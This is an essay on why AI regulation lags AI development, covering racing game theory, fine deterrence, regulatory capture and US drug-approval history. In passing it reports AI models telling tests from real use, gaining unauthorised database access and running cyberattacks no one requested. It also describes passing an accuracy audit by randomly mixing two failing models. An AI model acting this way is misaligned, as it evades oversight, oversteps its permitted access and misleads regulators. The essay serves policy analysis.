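# Why AI regulation may lag AI development, and what would make the rules enforceable

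## What regulatory lag is, and when it does harm

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology creating a risk and an authority enforcing a rule that addresses it. A common complaint about government is that rules for artificial intelligence (AI) arrive late or go unenforced. Developers release more capable systems every few months, while legislatures can take years to agree on a statute. Governments are divided about what to require, and companies profit from moving fast. Many people who accept this account conclude that binding rules must replace companies' voluntary restraint. Their opponents reply that legislators who act before anyone understands a risk will probably write a bad rule, and that some delay is worth having.

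### Terms, stages and dates

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Legislators often use a compute threshold to define which models a law covers. The law applies once a developer has used more than a given number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train a model. Operations are easy to count, but the count may not track how dangerous a model is. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, object that many more models than legislators intended have crossed such thresholds or soon will.

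A safety framework sets out how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Most such measures are still voluntary public commitments that a company can break without legal penalty.

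Enforcement means detecting a breach and imposing a consequence, such as a fine, a court order or a halt to sales. A law can be binding without being enforced. California's SB 53 is the first frontier AI law in the United States (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). It makes companies legally answerable for their own commitments. But according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the American advocacy group ARI, the state has no systematic way to check whether they comply and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

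Lag builds up in stages. Someone has to recognise the risk and convince others that it is real. A legislature has to pass a statute. An agency or standards body usually has to write detailed rules on what companies must do to comply, and then an authority has to catch those who break them. A government can be quick at one stage and very slow at the next, and giving the legislature more time does not help an agency that is short of inspectors. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave an example of an overstretched agency on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). Asked about hundreds of "rogue" stem cell clinics, Peter Marks of the US Food and Drug Administration said the agency lacked the capacity to go after all of them at once.

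We can compare regulatory lag across industries using four dates: when the risk became public knowledge, when somebody proposed a rule against it, when the rule became binding, and when an authority first enforced it. The last three are usually on record. The first takes judgement, because a few specialists may warn of a danger long before officials take it up, and a critic of government can make the lag look longer by picking the earliest warning. Whether a long lag did harm depends on what happened in the meantime and whether an earlier rule would have helped.

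### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can follow. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) describes technologies developing ever faster while legislatures deadlock, regulation becomes rigid and courts move slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight. The writer Larry Downes made a more sweeping claim in a 2009 book, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, holds that a pacing problem has always existed but worries that it has become much worse. Thierer, who quotes both, attributes the problem partly to the public, because people soon come to expect new products and politicians then find it very hard to take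 them away.

Even if legislatures worked quickly, they would face another difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He thought that a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are unknown, but that change has usually become slow and expensive by the time the harms are plain. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his main example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

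Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are cheap to correct if they prove mistaken. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot foresee air pollution cannot say how much to spend on monitoring for it. The remedy therefore requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge had denied. Croy argues that most technologies fall between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so people can predict their effects to some degree.

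Regulation has fared better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often does catch up with technology. Americans, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Regulators did best when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new production process gives off substances that chemists already understand. They struggled with newly identified mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to present all three difficulties. The article counts catching up as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly while the law is behind.

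### When waiting pays

If control often catches up, a government may do better to wait. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) takes this argument from finance. A firm that can invest but doesn't have to holds a "real option", which is worth money because the firm can decide later, with better information. A regulator that has not yet made a rule holds the same kind of option.

Suppose, for example, that a rule would cost industry $10 billion, which nobody could recover afterwards. There is an even chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, it does $6 billion of damage in the first year and $24 billion later, and adopting the rule would prevent any damage still to come. A year of use would show whether the technology is harmful. Never adopting the rule costs $15 billion on average and adopting it at once costs $10 billion, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting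 a year costs only $8 billion on average. The expected damage in that year is $3 billion, and the rule adds an average of $5 billion because the government adopts it only if the technology proves harmful.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* the damage that a year's delay would do if the technology is harmful, and *C* the cost of the rule. Acting now costs *C*; waiting costs *pH* + *pC*. Waiting is better when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when the expected damage from delay is smaller than the expected saving from not adopting a useless rule. The inequality assumes that the rule costs the same next year and that the year settles the question. Changing any of these conditions can reverse the answer:

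| Change to the example | Act now ($ billion) | Wait a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| The first year's use sets off harm that no later rule can stop, $14 billion in all | 10 | 12 |
| The technology spreads so far in the year that the rule then costs $18 billion | 10 | 12 |
| The technology changes so much that the year's evidence settles nothing | 10 | 13 |

In the last case, the government still faces a 50% chance of $24 billion in damage after waiting a year. It then adopts the rule anyway, so the delay has only exposed it to a year of risk.

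Economists reached similar results for pollution long before the AI debate. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that the money firms spend on compliance is hard to recover, which favours waiting, and that damage to nature is hard to reverse, which favours acting early. In Pindyck's numerical case, a $2 billion policy looks worthwhile today, yet waiting ten years is better by $0.087 billion. If the pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Widening the range of possible damage while keeping the average the same makes waiting more attractive in this model, because a government that acted early would have more to regret if the damage turned out small. But the model assumes that damage rises in proportion to pollution, whereas many people fear that the harm from AI could suddenly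 get much worse at some point.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) used the option argument to support early action against possible catastrophes. He argued that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that the possibility of catastrophe does much to settle whether to restrict AI. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the total risk if authoritarian states continued the research, and powerful AI might itself avert a pandemic or a nuclear war.

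The case for delaying a technology depends heavily on how people learn about its harms. If time and laboratory testing are enough to reveal them, delay only forgoes the technology's benefits in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only through use, so delaying the technology also delays the evidence. Illustrative numbers for this model could be a benefit of 1 per period, damage of 3 per period if the technology is harmful, a 40% chance that it is, and a second period that counts for 90% as much as the first. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first period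 but reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful technology at that point, the expected total over both periods is a gain of 0.34; if it cannot, the expected total is a loss of 0.38.

Testing before release might supply the evidence without the exposure, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and over time. In its model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The model assumes that the penalty for exceeding the cap is so large that no company ever does, but a real regulator would have to detect a violation before it could penalize the company.

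Advocates of delay can also point to history. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Dickinson and Frazier add that bad statutes tend to stay because businesses reorganise around them and then have an interest in keeping them. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread the use of potentially toxic flame retardants, whose harm to health people understood only later. Delaying new rules also need not leave AI unregulated. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and Dickinson and Frazier expect courts to extend defamation and product liability law to it case by case.

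If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier would have them use sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless the legislature renews it. Such clauses weaken the case for waiting more than they acknowledge, because the option to wait is worth most when rules are hard to repeal. In the example above, suppose that repeal after a harmless year recovered half of the $10 billion. Acting at once would then cost $7.5 billion on average, less than the $8 billion for waiting.

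### Soft law as a stopgap

Soft law is a middle option between a statute and no rules at all. It consists of guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts don't enforce directly. Marchant defended it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), mainly because binding law may never come. About fifteen years earlier, others in discussions of nanotechnology had insisted on binding law, but in 2021 the United States still had none specific to nanotechnology. Governments and industries can write soft law quickly, apply it across borders and drop it if it fails. It can also become indirectly enforceable over time, when courts hold companies liable for ignoring an established standard or insurers refuse to cover them.

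Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez found, however, that about two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI they collected had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. The programmes that worked better tended to have indirect enforcement, as in stem cell research, where leading journals refuse papers from scientists who do not follow the agreed standards. Marchant concedes that AI companies are harder to persuade when a guideline would reduce their profits. As a stopgap, soft law therefore depends on someone who can put pressure on those who ignore it, such as a journal, an insurer or a government that might legislate.

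### The evidence dilemma

Evidence about last year's AI models may be a poor guide to this year's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which compounds to more than tenfold in two years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, put the pace by then at tenfold in a single year, though it predicted a slowdown. Two years is the length of one US Congress. Dickinson and Frazier, writing in September 2025, counted hundreds of AI bills in the previous session, many of which never passed their chambers. However, task length does not measure danger, and a model can improve a great deal without needing a new rule.

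*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), found that several hypothetical risks had become documented ones within about a year of California passing SB 53 in 2025. Models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI evolves so quickly that acting prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies, while delay could leave society open to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues had used the same term in February 2026. The problem resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that Collingridge could count on knowledge of a technology improving as it aged, whereas AI keeps changing while people study it.

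Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it requires companies to disclose evidence about risks, which government bodies can then check. The law therefore comes before the evidence, reversing the usual order. Rinehart's argument assumes that a government will learn by waiting, but frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise and may keep their findings to themselves unless they have a duty to disclose them.

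Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but to spend almost without limit on expertise, secure testing and flexible legal powers, since these take years to build. A government that starts preparing only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. The plan works only if officials are willing to use those powers when the time comes. They may not be if companies or countries are racing each other, or if the regulator has come to serve the industry.

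## How competition and profit can weaken rules

Rules for AI can fail even when most people involved want them to work. A company that spends time on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. A fine may be smaller than the profit from breaking the rule. The companies a rule would bind often have more influence over it than the people it would protect. A government can fix any one of these problems and still face the others.

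### The race between companies

Suppose two companies are each about to release a new model. Each can wait until it finishes its safety tests, or rush. In each pair of numbers below, the first shows how good the outcome is for Company A and the second for Company B.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B waits, company A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Rushing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both companies rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited.

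Rushing always gains a company exactly 1, so an expected penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice whatever the other company does. Both companies then wait, neither is penalized, and each gets 3 instead of 2. Companies in this position could sincerely want a rule that restrains them all. But the rule has to apply to both. If only A faces the penalty, A waits while B rushes, and A gets 1, which is less than the 2 it would get with no rule.

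Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. They judge these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers have trouble telling how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They also concede that there may be no advantage to being first, and without one there would be no race. A company that enters late can copy the leader's research and sometimes does better.

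### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

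A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by taking more risks.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or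 total safety if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams *n* or the enmity *e* between them rises.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weaker teams take the bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. A leader with a close rival is then the most reckless. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

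| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Rivalry and enmity raise the danger, as most people would expect, but Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of capabilities does too. But adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal (high μ) and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. When μ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

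AI companies publish their models' test scores, so they are probably closest to the last column. That doesn't mean governments should encourage secrecy. In this model, the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is, but Askell and colleagues argue that openness about whether a company is keeping its safety promises makes other companies more willing to keep theirs. Racing may reduce that openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and so makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

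The model is very simple. It assumes a single finish line, a disaster that is equally bad for every team, and no customers, courts or regulators. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead spreads development over many rounds, makes safe development both slower and more expensive, and puts the risk on the company that takes it. Real AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies would race to stay ahead for as long as the lead was worth having. The formulas explain why companies might take too many risks, but nobody can measure enmity or μ well enough to estimate how many.

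### When trust is enough

The payoffs in the first table may be wrong. A company that rushes while its rival waits might get only 2.5, because some customers avoid its product or its managers worry about an accident. Each company then does better by matching its rival, whether the rival waits or rushes. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, and Askell and colleagues note that it is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma.

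Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will wait. Waiting gives A an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), and rushing gives it 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Waiting is better if *p*, which measures A's trust in B, is above two-thirds. In the original table, no amount of trust would have been enough, since rushing was better by 1 even if A was certain that B would wait. An expected legal penalty of 0.5 for rushing would be too small to stop the race in that table, but here it lowers the trust required from two-thirds to one-third.

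Askell and colleagues give five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they all do well when everyone is careful, they all do badly when nobody is, a careful company loses little when its rival cheats, and the rival gains little by cheating. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to cooperate, because each can retaliate if another cheats. But an agreement to develop AI responsibly may be so vague that nobody can tell whether a company has broken it.

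Companies would have less reason to rush if customers paid more for safer products. Most customers cannot judge an AI system's safety, but an insurer might judge it for them and charge more to cover a poorly tested system. Insurance works best for harms that are common, limited in size and easy to trace to a product. Askell and colleagues point out that an AI disaster could cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, and that diffuse harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, may be hard to trace to any one company.

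The American nuclear power and chemical industries have both tried to regulate themselves. Nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly partly because of its agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. If so, trust in the nuclear industry depends partly on the possibility of punishment.

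### When a fine deters

A company that is thinking of breaking a rule has to consider how likely it is to be caught. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice: people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a company that cares only about profit, a fine deters when

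*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that an authority detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains.

Take a hypothetical company with revenue of $50 billion a year. By skipping a safety test it can release a model early and gain 2% of one month's revenue, about $83 million. A fine of $1 million would not stop it even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion, would stop it once the chance of detection exceeded about 5.6%. (The two fines are close to the ceilings in California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.)

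A fixed fine also deters larger companies less than smaller ones. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the same shortcut is worth $830,000, so a $1 million fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above 83%. The smaller company might obey a rule that the larger one could break at a profit. A fine set as a percentage of turnover avoids this problem because the gain and the fine grow together, so the chance of detection needed to deter either company stays at 5.6%.

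The result depends heavily on the gain, which is hard to estimate. If an early release wins customers who stay, the larger company might gain 2% of a whole year's revenue, or $1 billion. The 3% fine would then deter the company only if the chance of detection were above two-thirds.

A government can raise the expected fine by charging more or by catching more offenders. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, show why economists often favour charging more. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both cost an offender $1,000 on average, but the second needs less spending on enforcement. But nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. Becker also says people with judicial experience commonly believe that the likelihood of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment does.

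A fine based on the harm done may need to be much bigger than one based on the offender's gain. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic case, the best fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect a quarter of offences, the fine should be $4,000. Someone who expects to pay for all the harm they do will offend only if they gain more than others lose. For a breach that does $100 billion of damage, with the same chance of detection, the fine would be $400 billion, which is eight years' revenue for the hypothetical company. A fine cannot make a company pay for all the harm of a catastrophe, so a government worried about catastrophes has to step in before the harm occurs.

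The $83 million example leaves out several things that could change the answer. Skipping a test is more tempting because it also saves the cost of the test. But a scandal may drive customers away, and injured people may sue. A court order can also cost more than any fine. If the hypothetical company had to stop selling for a month, it would lose up to $4.2 billion in revenue, nearly three times the 3% fine. A company that expects such an order may obey a law even if the fines look trivial.

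Detecting violations is also difficult. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can only test a system from the outside, on a limited number of cases, while the company knows how it built the system. The paper proves that the regulator can design incentives that keep out every company that breaks the rule, without driving away any that comply, only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails.

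Suppose a rule requires at least 75% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 60% for the first group and 100% for the second, and another model scores the reverse. Both models fail, but a company that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 80% for both groups and passes, without having improved either model. A regulator that looks only at results cannot reject this company without also rejecting an honest one whose single model scores 80% for both groups. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists with several separate requirements are especially likely to have this weakness.

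### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

Legislators set the size of fines and the number of inspectors, and the regulated companies have a strong interest in both. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in 1965 why a small group with a lot at stake tends to out-organise a large one. Olson (2008) notes in *collective action*, a dictionary entry summarising the theory, that people benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it. If ten identical firms share an interest, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own lobbying, but in a group of a million each member gets only a millionth, so hardly anyone lobbies.

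Suppose that weakening a safety rule would earn five AI companies $1 billion between them and cost 200 million people $2 billion. The country as a whole would lose, but each company would gain $200 million, enough to hire many lobbyists, while each person would lose $10 and might never hear of the change. With AI, the losses may be even harder to notice because they are often a slightly higher risk of something that has not happened yet. Large groups can organise if they offer members benefits that non-members can't get, as professional associations do, but Olson found no major country in which most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

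In *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They offer political parties votes and money in return, and a politician who refuses them can expect them to back an opponent. Stigler thought that an industry with enough power most wants to keep out new competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler's article is the classic account of regulatory capture, although it never uses the term.

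Regulatory capture can make a rule too weak or too strict. Companies may get a safety requirement dropped, or they may support one that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, think that Stigler was right to study regulators' incentives but overstated the power of business. Within about ten years of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if rules exist to protect incumbents. It had also introduced extensive consumer and environmental rules that industry opposed. Some of Stigler's evidence was weak, too. He found that states set lower weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed more with trucks. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence, but states with long rail hauls may have fewer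 people, in which case heavy trucks endanger fewer of them. The theory gives a good reason to expect pressure on AI rules, but not to assume that the companies will win, particularly once the public has begun to pay attention.

### Leaving, falling behind and running short of staff

Companies can also threaten to leave. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate without much trouble, so a country that regulates alone may end up competing with others to offer the most lenient rules. The threat's credibility depends on the rule. A company can escape a limit on training by training its models abroad. But if the rule covers every model sold in the country, a company that moves its head office must still comply or give up its customers there. A government with a large market can therefore ignore such threats more easily than one with a small market.

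Governments also compete with one another. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. A Quartz article on the essay described governments as tempted by economic growth, military advantage or both. Such a government may pass a weaker law, or pass a strict one and then hesitate to halt its own leading company's work while a rival state continues.

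Some writers deny that countries are trapped in this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual view that countries developing AGI, or artificial general intelligence, face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases the dangers, that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If a rushed system is likely to harm the country that builds it, rushing alone is no longer worth 4, and the dilemma may become an assurance game.

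But this restrains governments only if they believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With so many programmes, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody, even if most others judge the risk correctly.

Even a government that wants to enforce its rules needs people who can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot assess risks may be too strict as well as too lenient. Staff who can assess them are expensive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. Karpf expects an outside evaluator who works in the same office for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for a job there. Public inspectors face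 the same temptation, and those who hope to move to a company may be lenient with it. A shortage of inspectors also weakens deterrence by making violations less likely to be detected. In the example above, the 3% fine deters the company if the chance of detection is 10% but not if it is 5%.

### Companies that ask for rules

Some AI companies ask for strict rules even though weak ones may be more profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" instead, by showing that a careful company could also succeed commercially and by getting AI companies to compete on safety.

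Over the preceding months, Amodei had become convinced that this was not enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes that AI companies slow down in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second would need other companies to participate and, in part, government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

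Amodei has not given up on a race to the top, and he presents the plan as a way to encourage one. But the plan fits the first payoff table fairly well, because a company can demonstrate good faith by itself but loses ground if it slows down alone. Anthropic's own success is ambiguous evidence of whether customers reward safety. Karpf describes the company as winning the AI race, but customers may just as well have chosen its models because they were better at the work.

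Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its competitors adopt testing it already does. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also doubts that the evaluators would achieve much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Without such backing, Karpf expects the evaluators' relationship with the companies to be closer to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* goes further, charging that Amodei's warnings conveniently crush the competition.

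Other industries offer some support for this suspicion. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose work is discussed in Conversable Economist (2022), points out that large, established firms can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. He also says that the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman does not conclude that such rules are bad on balance, since they may still protect health or make banks safer.

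A company's motive is thus a poor guide to the merit of its proposal. In the first payoff table, a penalty that binds both companies benefits each of them and spares the public two rushed models. A costly testing rule might reduce competition by driving some developers out, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually lowers the chance of disaster. Legislators could protect small developers by exempting them, but in the same model this can be dangerous, at least where risk-taking can make up for a lack of skill. If the law holds only the large teams to total safety, an exempt team that takes no precautions can overtake any rival whose capability exceeds its own by less than 1.

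## Medicines in the United States, 1906 to 1962: approval before sale

An American drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. This requirement, called pre-market approval, is one of the strictest controls a government can place on a product, and some people now propose it for AI models. Congress arrived at it in three steps, in 1906, 1938 and 1962. The second and third bills each stalled until a disaster prompted Congress to pass them.

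### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the sale across state lines of drugs whose labels misstated their ingredients or purity. In 1912 Congress also outlawed false therapeutic claims on labels, as *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts. A company with a truthful label could still sell a drug that nobody had tested. By the 1930s many people considered the law obsolete, but they disagreed bitterly about what should replace it, and in 1937 a new bill was stalled in Congress.

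That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had used safely as a tablet and powder against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, which medical journals had already reported. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* in The Scientist.

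The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracing the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six gallons had caused all the deaths. The FDA could seize the product because its label was false. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it.

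Massengill pleaded guilty to 174 counts and paid $26,000, or about $250 for each death. This was the maximum fine, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. The owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," and legally he was largely right.

### The 1938 Act and thalidomide

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe for its intended use. The FDA normally had 60 days to reject the application, and 180 at most. If the agency didn't find a flaw and reject the application in that time, the company could start selling the drug.

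Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes two other gaps. The FDA could not require proof that a drug worked, although it did consider effectiveness when judging lifesaving drugs, because insulin would have failed a strict safety test. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to "qualified" investigators, who tested them on people with almost no supervision.

Thalidomide, a sedative, exposed the second gap. When the Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, did not trust the safety data and kept asking for more. Global Health NOW reports that the company withdrew its application once it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects. The drug affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

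In one sense the 1938 Act worked, since Kelsey had used its powers. But by then Merrell had distributed over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 American doctors, who did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. About 20,000 people received it, including at least 624 pregnant women. Ten babies had deformities after their mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy. Seidman attributes the narrow escape to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should count on.

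### What Congress kept of Kefauver's bill

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but for a different reason. His antitrust subcommittee heard that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. When industry spokesmen stressed how many failures lay behind each successful drug, a former medical director of a drug company replied that the real problem was that companies "market so many of their failures".

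Kefauver's original bill aimed to lower drug prices and tighten control of the industry, but it did not win enough support in the Senate. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a heavily revised version that emphasised safety and efficacy. *Orphans in the Market* reports that this version omitted most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962, according to the FDA's history.

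The industry lost on testing but won most of the argument about prices. Public alarm about deformed babies overcame its resistance on safety, but high prices had caused no comparable alarm. The main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which had not been needed to stop thalidomide because Kelsey had held it back on safety grounds.

### How approval enforces itself

The amendments required "substantial evidence" of a drug's effects from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. A company also had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could stop or change the tests. According to an FDA summary, the agency also gained regular factory inspections and control over prescription drug advertising. The FDA had 180 days to decide on an application, but a drug no longer went on sale just because the agency had not decided in time.

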